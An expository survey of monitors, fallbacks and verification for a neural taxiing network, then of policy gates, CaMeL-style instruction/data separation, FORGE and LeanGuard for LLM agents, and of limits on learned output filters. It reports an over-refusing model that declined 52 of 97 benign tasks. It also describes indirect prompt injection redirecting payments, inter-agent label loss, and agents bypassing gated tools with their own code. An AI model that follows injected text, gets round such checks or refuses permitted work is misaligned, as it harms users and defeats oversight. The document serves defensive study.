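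The researchers combined these rates with simple models of the steering code and the aircraft to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. The program PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, by moving more than 8 m from the line, or turn more than 35 degrees. A query over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. The chain's size depends on the number of classes, not the number of weights, so the method works for a network of any size.

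The published rates are enough to calculate the probability of one failure by hand. An aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. In about 27 per cent of cases the steering code turns it right, mostly because the network has estimated a left heading. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. The code will turn it right again only if the network makes certain further errors, which have a probability of 3.7 per cent. In the model, a second right turn takes the aircraft past 35 degrees, so the probability of this failure within two steps is about 1 per cent. This figure applies only to the model, in which every turn changes the heading by a whole class.

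Multiplying 27 per cent by 3.7 per cent also assumes that the second error is independent of the first. The two images come from the same place moments apart, so a shadow that confused the network in one is probably still there in the other. If so, the true probability could be much higher. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume their test images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions do not change.

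They also calculated confidence intervals, since error rates from a limited set of images are only estimates. This was much slower, and they could not go beyond four steps within the two-hour limit.

Changing conditions are a serious problem for TaxiNet. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. With equal numbers of each, the combined figure would be about 73 per cent, which is too low for bright conditions and too high for dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table for each condition and link the resulting chains. They can also bound the probability of failure when the order of the conditions is unknown. The bound doesn't cover conditions for which nobody collected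 images, such as snow.

### The weakest assumption about the network

Another analysis does without error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, worked out which estimates the network can give without endangering the aircraft. They used *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which splits one proof into two:

```
If   the steering code and aircraft are safe whenever the network satisfies A,
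and  the network satisfies A,
then the whole system is safe.
```

They wanted the *weakest assumption*, which is the least restrictive A that guarantees safety. A network satisfies it exactly when the system with that network is safe. A program finds this assumption by letting the network's estimates take any values and exploring everything the steering code and aircraft could then do. It excludes every sequence of estimates that could lead to an accident, and the remaining sequences make up A.

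The assumption tolerates many errors. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m right of the line and pointing more than 11.67 degrees to the right. With three classes each for position and heading, the network can give nine estimates. Three of them are safe because they make the steering code turn left, which is what the aircraft needs. One of these three is correct, and the other two get either the position or the heading wrong.

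The assumption stays small enough to use as a monitor even when the model of the steering code and aircraft is large. With the nine combinations, the model has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 classes for position, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues add a monitor because they consider it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption A. The monitor checks each estimate and stops the aircraft if the sequence so far violates A. They used PRISM to confirm that, in the model with this monitor, the aircraft never breaks either safety limit. But the probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. Any fixed risk of a stop at each step would have this effect. If that risk were one in 1,000, the monitor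 would stop half of all runs within about 700 steps.

The guarantee holds for any network, but it depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. The monitor receives only the network's estimates, but it can infer the aircraft's true position because the model fixes where the aircraft starts and how each command moves it. In the model, an aircraft pointing straight and commanded to go straight stays at the same distance from the line. If a crosswind pushes a real aircraft sideways while the network keeps placing it on the line, the monitor will not intervene. Collins's GPS monitor could detect this drift because it measures the aircraft's movement.

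### Monitors that fail together

Several monitors are much safer than one if they fail independently. If each of three is wrong once in 1,000 checks, all three are wrong together once in a billion. But if a single cause defeats all three once in 100,000 checks, they fail together 10,000 times as often.

The three distance monitors in the Boeing demonstration work in different ways but are not fully independent. Like the network, the computer-vision monitor depends on camera images and visible markings. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured centreline markings among the causes that could take an aircraft too far from the line, and such markings could mislead both the network and this monitor. The GPS monitor adds up velocities, so a constant velocity error of 0.1 m/s becomes a position error of 3 m after 30 seconds. The system corrects this drift by resetting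 the GPS position to the computer-vision estimate, so any error in that estimate passes to the GPS monitor. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two and can inherit the same error.

Using different designs is the established defence against shared faults. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. Different software helps with that, but it can't protect two systems from a fault in a camera or painted line they both rely on.

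The assumptions behind a proof can also fail. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, presents a way to monitor them directly. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption holds, and the system combines these estimates into a single confidence that the proof still applies. In the simplest case it multiplies them, so 0.95 and 0.90 give about 0.86. In tests on a simple car-control task and an underwater vehicle, the combined figure predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did. The method has the same weakness, because it treats the assumptions as failing independently once certain conditions are known.

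### Detecting unfamiliar images

A network often performs badly on images unlike those it learned from, so an alarm for unfamiliar images seems an obvious safeguard. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes one method, *conformal anomaly detection*, and lists an airport image dataset among its tests. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild familiar images. If it rebuilds a new image poorly, the image gets a high strangeness score.

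The detector compares this score with those of familiar images it has set aside. Suppose there are 999 of these, and four score at least as high as the new image. Counting the new image itself, that makes five out of 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the detector raises an alarm whenever this share is below 1 per cent, it will do so for at most about 1 per cent of familiar images.

At two checks per second, that still allows a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. An operator can lower the threshold, but the detector will then miss more of the images it should catch. The method limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed images, because nobody can sample from all the ways an image might be unfamiliar.

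An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a proof that a car will not crash. Familiar images can also produce wrong estimates. In the 2023 analysis, TaxiNet misclassified the heading in 30 per cent of the test images, which were meant to be typical of what the aircraft would encounter.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a guard that checks for signs of error instead of unfamiliarity. On a separate set of 5,554 images, a program searched for patterns of activity inside the network that occurred only when its estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One such pattern appeared in 755 images. The guard rejects any image that produces one of the more common of these error patterns.

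The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images. According to the published counts, the network had put the heading in the wrong class for 3,333 images, and the guard rejected 1,143 of these, about a third. It also rejected 840 images that the network had put in the correct heading class, though the network may have got the distance wrong for some of them. Among the images that passed, the share with the correct heading class rose from 70 to 76 per cent. This is a useful improvement, but the heading class was still wrong for almost a quarter of the images that passed.

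When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If each image had an independent 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, the chance of ten in a row would be about three in 100 million. But low sun shining into the camera could affect consecutive images, making ten rejections in a row far more likely.

Grosvenor and colleagues cite evidence that a network's confidence estimates get worse as conditions move away from the training data, which is when the system most needs them to detect errors. The Boeing demonstration does not rely on these estimates for safety. Its confidence monitor only helps to decide when the aircraft can return to normal taxiing, and the distance monitors keep running afterwards.

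### A fallback that is safe

Taxiing is an easy case for a fallback because the aircraft can usually stop. But a stopped aircraft blocks the runway, so the Collins team required the system to minimise unnecessary stops there. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so for its next project, on collision avoidance, the team planned to use a conventional avoidance function as the fallback. Cofer's slides also raise the possibility that for some tasks no one can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network itself.

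Another option is to hand control to a pilot, which Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* mentions as a possible response to repeated failed checks. The switching rule then has to allow for the pilot's reaction time. If the pilot needs two seconds, the aircraft can drift another 3 m, so the threshold in the example falls from 4.25 m to 1.25 m. Boeing's requirement allowed the aircraft to be up to 1.5 m from the line, so the monitor would call the pilot during normal taxiing. The operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone, would have needed an even larger margin.

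He and Schumann add a step before the fallback. They had two versions of the centreline network, one with a slight bias on one side of the line and one with large errors far out on the opposite side. Their system can switch to whichever network did better in simulations of similar conditions, and it uses the fallback only if neither is good enough. This keeps the aircraft moving, but the second network has been verified no more than the first. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so one simulator can complete about 480 a day. If the runs were random and none failed, they would be evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. He and Schumann also warn that the system must not switch back and forth between controllers or cause sudden movements when it switches.

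Engineers have also tested the general design in flight. Ancel (2024) reports NASA tests on small drones. A system that ran independently of the unassured autopilot assessed risks in real time and started contingency actions, automatically or through the pilot.

### What the authorities ask for in 2026

EASA asks for evidence about the network itself as well as the system around it. Its first guidance, from 2021, sets objectives that He and Schumann apply to centreline tracking. The developer has to define the range of inputs, check that the images have correct labels, and measure the trained network on test data. It must also give "quantifiable generalization guarantees", meaning numerical limits on how much worse the network may perform on new images. It then has to decide whether the system needs further measures to reduce risk. A monitor with a fallback is one such measure, so under this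 guidance it supplements the evidence about training rather than replacing it.

That guidance covered only systems that assist a human. As the first section described, EASA's later rules and the joint standard remain unfinished, and the FAA wants measurements of the deployed model's error. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government-funded project from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance among other methods. It found that it was still uncertain how to certify such systems.

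Grosvenor and colleagues argue that European and US guidance and the research literature now agree on a pattern: an independent monitor, hard limits on what the learned component can do, and a human supervisor. They work for a company that sells a system built on this pattern. They acknowledge that their sources range from concept papers to an unfinished standard and do not form a single set of rules. They cite an airspace management system that the FAA put into service in September 2026 as its first use of AI. Human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

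According to Cofer's 2020 slides, F3269's developers hoped the FAA would agree that a monitor built to the standard was enough to let an operator change the learned function without recertifying the aircraft. The 4.25 m rule could support this, because none of its numbers comes from the network, so its proof would still hold after retraining. However, the error rates and the guard's patterns are specific to one set of weights, and engineers would have to measure them again after every retraining.

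## An email and payments assistant: fixed rules on a language model's actions

TaxiNet outputs two numbers, which conventional code turns into a steering angle, whereas a language model can write almost anything. When a program connects the model to an email account or a bank's payment service, some of that text can send an email or make a payment. Such a program is called an *agent*. The model receives a request, proposes a call to a tool, reads the result and proposes the next call, until it has finished the task. Each call consists of a tool name and specific arguments, so ordinary code can check it without knowing why the model proposed it.

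Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

### A gate that remembers

A developer could put these rules in the model's instructions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that this makes violations less likely but can't prevent them, because the model may misread or ignore an instruction. Removing a tool prevents its misuse, but also its legitimate use. Ordinary permissions also don't depend on what the agent did earlier. If an agent reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company, the two steps together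 may be a leak even if each can be harmless alone.

A policy gate can use this history. Ray's gate receives each proposed call along with a record of the calls that have already gone through. A simple gate for the three rules could look like this:

```
def gate(call):
    if access_revoked:
        return "block"
    if call.tool == "transfer":
        key = (call.to, today())
        if spent[key] + call.amount > 1000:
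            return "block"
        spent[key] = spent[key] + call.amount
    if call.tool == "send_email":
        if has_personal_data(call.body) and call.to not in approved:
            return "block"
    return "allow"
```

Suppose the assistant proposes four payments on one day, with a cap of £1,000.

| Proposed payment | Recipient's total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
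| £600 to Alder Supplies | £0 | £600 | Allow |
| £500 to Alder Supplies | £600 | £1,100 | Block |
| £500 to Birch Print | £0 | £500 | Allow |
| £400 to Alder Supplies | £600 | £1,000 | Allow |

The blocked payment moved no money, so Alder's total stays at £600 and the fourth payment can use the remaining £400. Birch Print has its own total. The model can't evade the cap by splitting a large payment into small ones, because the gate adds them up. But if the bank listed one supplier under two names, the gate would keep two totals and the supplier could receive twice the cap. The gate also needs the right date, which in Ray's version comes from a trusted clock. If the model could supply the date itself, it could start a new day whenever it reached the cap.

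This gate adds each payment to the total before the money leaves. If it waited for the bank's reply, two payments in quick succession could both pass the test before either was added to the total. However, a payment the bank rejects still uses up part of the day's allowance unless further code restores that amount.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

The cap is a *safety property*, a rule whose violations always occur at a definite moment. If the assistant breaks the cap, it does so with one particular payment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. The rule on revoked access is also a safety property, since the first message sent after the revocation breaks it.

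Ray proves a theorem about when a gate can enforce such rules. The calls that go through must never violate the rule, and a sequence of calls that complies with the rule must go through unchanged. The second requirement excludes a gate that blocks everything. Given reliable answers to the factual tests in a rule, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can track the information needed to recognise a violation. This information is one running total per recipient per day for the cap, and a single yes or no for revoked access.

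One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the necessary information, checks whether the proposed call would complete a violation, and blocks the call if so. The other half shows that no gate can enforce a rule that isn't a safety property. Such a rule forbids at least one sequence of calls even though every beginning of that sequence could still continue in a permitted way. At each call, the gate has only the beginning of the sequence, and blocking the call would disrupt a permitted sequence. It therefore has to allow every call, and so allows the whole forbidden sequence.

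Ray's example of such a rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment that the gate cannot reverse once it goes through. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the assistant has broken the rule, but there is no moment at which it broke it, because a confirmation could always arrive the next day. If the gate blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed.

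An *edit automaton*, a more powerful monitor described in earlier theory, can hold a payment until its confirmation arrives. This works if the confirmation is a manager's approval, which can come before the payment, but not if it is a supplier's receipt, which comes only afterward. A designer could instead choose a similar rule that is a safety property, such as allowing no new payment to a supplier while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The gate could enforce this rule by storing one more piece of information. The rule would limit the loss to one unconfirmed payment per supplier, but the supplier might still never confirm.

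A second result concerns checking the rules before anyone uses them. A developer might want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray shows that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. If counters only go up and the gate compares each with a fixed number, as in the cap, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time.

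The guarantee doesn't cover the rule on personal data because it depends on "reliable answers". The program can check the cap with an addition and a comparison, but has_personal_data has to judge what a text means. An email can reveal that someone is ill without containing a name or a number. Developers usually give this judgement to a second trained model, so the gate is only as reliable as that model, which can be wrong.

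### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The three rules also leave a serious gap. The assistant reads email from strangers, and a language model may follow instructions it finds there, which is called *indirect prompt injection*. If such an email leads the assistant to send £400 to a stranger, the gate allows the payment because it is within the cap. To block it, the gate would need information about where the instruction to pay came from.

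CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and other trusted information, and writes a short program for the task. A reading model handles untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the calls. For the request to pay Alder Supplies' latest invoice, the planning model might write:

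```
email  = find_email("latest invoice from Alder Supplies")
amount = reading_model("What is the total due?", email)
transfer("Alder Supplies", amount)
```

The planning model never receives the email, so text hidden in the email can't add a fourth line to the program or change the recipient. The hidden text may still lead the reading model to return a wrong amount.

The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Here the recipient comes from the user and the amount from an email. A developer can write rules that use these labels, such as a rule that the recipient of a transfer must never come from an email. With this rule and the cap, an attacker who controls the invoice could raise the amount to £1,000 but could not redirect the money.

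Labels also make it possible to restate the rule on personal data in a form that code can check reliably. The interpreter can treat everything from the customer database as personal, without judging the text itself, and block emails that contain it unless the recipient may read it. This rule isn't quite the same as the original. It would block an email whose only database content was a delivery date, and it would miss personal details that the user had typed into the request.

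*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the basic guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can only follow a plan fixed by trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. If the planning model writes "pay today if the invoice is overdue, otherwise on Friday", whoever wrote the invoice can choose the payment date.

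The design makes agents less capable because the planning model must commit to a plan before it receives any results. If an invoice contains a note about a missing order number, an ordinary agent can look the number up, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan provided for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most of the failures on legitimate tasks. The planning model also needs the form of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added this to every tool's description.

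One advantage of a complete plan is that a program can check it before the agent acts. CaMeL applies its own rules to one call at a time, as the agent makes it. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a diagram of every point the plan can reach and every step it can take from there. A standard tool called a model checker then searches all the paths. If it finds one that breaks a rule, it returns that path, and the planning model can revise the plan before the agent sends any email.

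This method can handle rules about what must eventually happen. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, a security team's agent must resolve an incident ticket or pass it on before it finishes. A similar check could establish that every path with a payment later asks for a confirmation. A gate can't ensure this because it has no access to later steps. But the check covers only the request, not the supplier's reply. It can also reject safe plans because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

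### When one agent calls another

Many companies divide work among several agents. One agent takes the user's request and calls others, such as an email agent and a payments agent, as it would call a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system isn't safe even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

This happens because each agent treats the message from the agent that called it as a trusted request. If the message includes text from a web page, the second agent's planning model receives that text as part of its instructions. Both agents worked as designed, since the first handled the text as data and the second planned only from the request it received. But the label that marked the text as untrusted was lost between them. In a test with three agents, this led to an email that the user had not asked for.

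They also prove that this result holds beyond the one test. The proof covers systems with more than one agent in which the agents form a hierarchy, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass results along. In every such system, some user request makes an agent's plan depend on untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keep their labels when they move to the second agent. That agent's planning model receives only the instruction.

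Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the designs on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of a standard test called AgentDojo. For each model and design, they ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with an attack. They set no further rules on the calls, so the results show the effect of separating instructions from data.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
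|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents exploited the weakness in messages between agents.

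The loss of usefulness is large for the older models and smaller for the newer ones. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even though they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks. It completed 67 tasks without CaMeL, so it can't have refused all 52 under every design. On the other 45, its success fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent. In a separate test with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2.

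GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without help, so adding multi-CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks it completed by almost a quarter, with no measurable gain in security. The argument for the guarantee is that it also covers attacks outside the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model they tried.

The guarantee assumes that the interpreter, which is part of the trusted base, tracks every dependency. The current interpreter is known to miss some. When untrusted data determine whether a line of the program runs, a value that depends on that line can keep its trusted label.

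### Checking the calls of any agent

CaMeL requires an agent that plans everything first. FORGE and LeanGuard, two systems from 2026, check calls from outside without changing how the agent works.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links items where one may have influenced another. Developers write rules in Datalog, a logical query language that can follow these links through any number of steps. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Because nobody can tell which parts of the conversation the model used, FORGE is deliberately cautious and treats each message from the model as depending on everything before it.

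This caution can make an agent almost useless if the rules are too broad. Palumbo and colleagues tested two sets of rules on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The program running the model also repeated the user's request after each batch of results. One set of rules blocked consequential calls whenever the conversation contained untrusted text. The other checked whether the user had requested the action and whether its recipient or target came from an acceptable source. Both sets made successful attacks rare, but the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the second.

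*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanGuard, whose rules are programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if some rule permits it, it meets every applicable requirement, and no prohibition covers it. If a fact that a rule needs is missing, LeanGuard blocks the call. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, LeanGuard's decision matches the mathematical definition of the rules. FORGE relies on an existing Datalog program to evaluate its rules correctly, so an error in that program could let a forbidden call through.

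Like the gate with the cap, LeanGuard records each call before the tool runs. If the bank's reply never arrives, the payment still counts towards the limit, and LeanGuard doesn't repeat it automatically.

| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, broad rules, AgentDojo | 14.1% and 0.6% | 83.7% and 33.2% |
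| FORGE, rules on each action, AgentDojo | 14.1% and 0.9% | 83.7% and 62.5% |
| LeanGuard, direct attacks, DTap | 57.9% and 5.9% | 53.1% and 12.5% |

The rows for the two systems cannot be compared directly, because the tests and the models differ. LeanGuard's figures come from DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, and from five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. LeanGuard made the agents less useful because Sankar and colleagues allowed them to read records but not to change any, so most tasks that required a change failed. They acknowledge that this overstates the protection a practical set of rules would give. The telecom tasks are more informative because they rarely required changes. On these tasks, the success rate of *direct* attacks, in which the malicious request comes from the user, fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, and the agents still completed about 75 per cent of the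 ordinary tasks.

Both teams also used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service with long written policies. The agents made at least 33 calls that LeanGuard's rules forbid, spread over 28 of the 1,390 runs without it, and none in the runs with it. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the agent learned only that a call had not gone through. When LeanGuard also named the rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9 per cent, and the difference from the unguarded agents could be due to chance.

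With larger models, FORGE raised success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks. Almost all of the improvement came from tasks in which it had blocked at least one call. Blocking can help because an agent that learns why a call failed can correct it, whereas a call that breaks the airline's policy usually makes the task fail. FORGE's checks took a median of less than a millisecond.

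Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for corrections to denied calls. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent requests 70, the search can propose 40, with a proof that the rules permit it. The search found a permitted call for 88 of 252 recorded denials that a change of arguments might have fixed, usually within about two milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on real tasks is unknown. A permitted amount may also be useless to the user, since a supplier who is owed 70 may not accept 40. The search therefore needs a separate condition specifying which changes preserve what the user wanted.

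Both systems' guarantees hold only if every consequential action passes through the check, the facts that the check uses are true, and the rules are written correctly. LeanGuard's developers had a language model draft the rules from the written policies and then corrected them by hand. A proof about the decision procedure can't reveal a requirement that they left out. Neither system checks the agent's written replies. In LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded in 41.0 per cent of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2 per cent with it.

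### A permitted payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Alder £400, and the company buys from both Alder Supplies and Alder Security. The invoice is from Alder Supplies, but the model picks Alder Security. The gate allows the payment because it is within the cap and the user has not revoked access. Tracking where values came from doesn't catch the mistake either, because no stranger's text influenced the choice. CaMeL would label the wrong recipient as trusted, since the planning model took it from the user's request.

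Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Such errors are common. On τ²-Bench, LeanGuard with its hints let through no call that broke the formal rules, yet the agents failed 29 per cent of the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a similar error in the maintenance tests. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a nearby machine or period, and the agent that had called it continued without detecting the substitution.

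The gate could apply a stricter rule, such as requiring every payment to match an open invoice from the same supplier for the same amount. This would block the mistaken payment to Alder Security, unless that company also had an open invoice for £400. But the rule depends on accurate invoice records, and somebody has to think of it before the error occurs.

The assistant could also ask the user to confirm. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once, so approval of a payment to Alder Supplies can't authorise one to Alder Security. This doesn't help if the user glances at "Alder, £400" and approves the wrong payment. Kaptein and colleagues warn that people who review many requests under time pressure may approve them as a formality. They suggest that the rules determine when to ask a person and what to show them, so that reviewers get fewer requests and more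 of the relevant context.

### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate can block only actions that pass through it. FORGE checks calls to the agent's tools and to common libraries for web requests, so it does not check a program that opens its own network connection. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write and run code could write its own function for sending email and avoid the gated tool. To prevent this, engineers have to restrict what the agent's computer can reach, whatever program the agent runs. This restriction depends on network settings and access rights, which they can inspect and test before starting the model.

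## Filters that are themselves learned

The gates in the previous section check an agent's tool calls but not its written replies, which can also do harm. Suppose a company wants its chat model never to give harmful instructions. A programmer can block a list of phrases, but the same instructions can be worded differently, and a chemistry teacher may use the listed phrases innocently. Developers therefore train a second model to assess each reply before the user receives it. This *learned filter* adds its own weights to the wrapper, and a reviewer can't check them by reading them, just as they couldn't with the weights of the lender's model.

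### When a perfect filter can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* whether better engineering could ever rid such a filter of mistakes. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a filter as a program that receives the user's prompt and the model's output and either blocks or passes the output. A filter is perfect if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can emit any finite text, a perfect filter for it exists exactly when the policy is *decidable*, meaning some algorithm can correctly sort every text into forbidden or permitted.

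If there is an algorithm that decides the policy, it can serve as the filter. To prove the converse, suppose someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a given text is forbidden. She runs the model on every prompt with every random seed, in a fixed order, until it produces the text. The search always ends, because the model can emit any text. She then gives the prompt and the text to the filter, which classifies the text correctly. The search and the filter together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

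If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of the exceptions. A filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones. For any policy that forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can tell from the code of an arbitrary filter whether it catches them all.

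A policy can be easy to state but undecidable, such as a ban on programs that would delete the user's files. For any program M, someone could write a second program that simulates M and deletes the files if M finishes. A perfect filter would have to block the second program exactly when M finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes. Ordinary code can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases, however, because checking whether a text contains one is decidable.

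It is less clear where "no harmful instructions" belongs. Amer and colleagues prove that such a policy is undecidable for an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion". For human readers, nobody has defined the set of harmful instructions precisely enough for the theorem to apply. The lack of a specification also prevented proofs about Uber's classifier, and it is a problem here whether or not the policy is decidable.

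Real chat services limit the length of their replies, so the number of possible replies is finite. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, if only as a list of verdicts too long to build. A shorter method may exist for a particular policy and limit, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every limit.

The theorem also does not set a lower bound on a filter's average error, because it does not take into account how often mistakes occur. Some finite set of texts covers more than 99.9 per cent of what a service will produce. A filter that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 1,000. Such a filter exists for every policy, but there is no general method of building one for an undecidable policy.

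Rules about actions can avoid the difficulty. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete files, but a monitor that observes each action can stop the program at the delete command. The payment cap worked for the same reason. Monitoring actions doesn't help when the action is to deliver a text and the rule concerns what the text means. For such rules, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for specified conditions of use and a specified adversary, instead of promising that something will never happen.

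### Misses and false blocks

A *miss* lets a forbidden output through, and a *false block* stops a permitted one. Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are forbidden. Its filter misses 5 per cent of the forbidden outputs and blocks 2 per cent of the permitted ones.

```
forbidden outputs that pass     5% of   1,000 =     50
permitted outputs blocked       2% of 999,000 = 19,980
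```

The filter blocks 20,930 outputs, of which only 950, or 4.5 per cent, are forbidden. Most of the people whose replies it blocks had therefore asked for nothing wrong. This happens even though both error rates look small, because permitted outputs are 999 times as common as forbidden ones.

Most learned filters return a score, and the wrapper blocks any output that reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks and increases misses. The same filter might offer the service these choices:

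| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Forbidden outputs that pass | Permitted outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 10% | 10 | 99,900 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2% | 50 | 19,980 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.2% | 200 | 1,998 |

The best available combinations of miss rate and false-block rate form a frontier, which Ray derives from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each output, the best rule divides how common the evidence is among forbidden outputs by how common it is among permitted ones, and blocks the output if the ratio is high enough. At a given miss rate, no other rule that uses the same evidence has fewer false blocks. Rearranging the code around a filter therefore can't improve on this frontier, but giving the filter more evidence can, such as the conversation that led to the reply.

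### Setting the threshold from examples

An operator who wants to keep misses below 5 per cent can choose the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which needs a set of forbidden examples but no assumption about how their scores are distributed. The detector of unfamiliar runway images used the same counting method to limit false alarms rather than misses.

Suppose the operator has 99 forbidden examples and blocks every output that scores at or above the fifth-lowest of them. If a new forbidden output resembles these examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order from lowest to highest. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, with n examples and a target miss rate of δ, the operator sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down.

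With 18 examples, (n + 1)δ is 0.95, which rounds down to zero. Blocking at or above the lowest of the 18 scores would allow a miss rate of 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent, just over the 5 per cent target. The only rule of this kind that meets the target is to block everything. The operator needs at least 19 forbidden examples before the method can let anything through, and even then it does not limit false blocks.

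The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the operator might have collected. About one such set in 20 produces a threshold with a true miss rate above 9 per cent, and the operator cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. The target is harder to meet when the filter checks many steps. To keep the risk for a ten-step task at 5 per cent, Ray's basic method allows 0.5 per cent per step, which requires at least 199 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this stricter per-step limit, but the operator then has to collect whole tasks.

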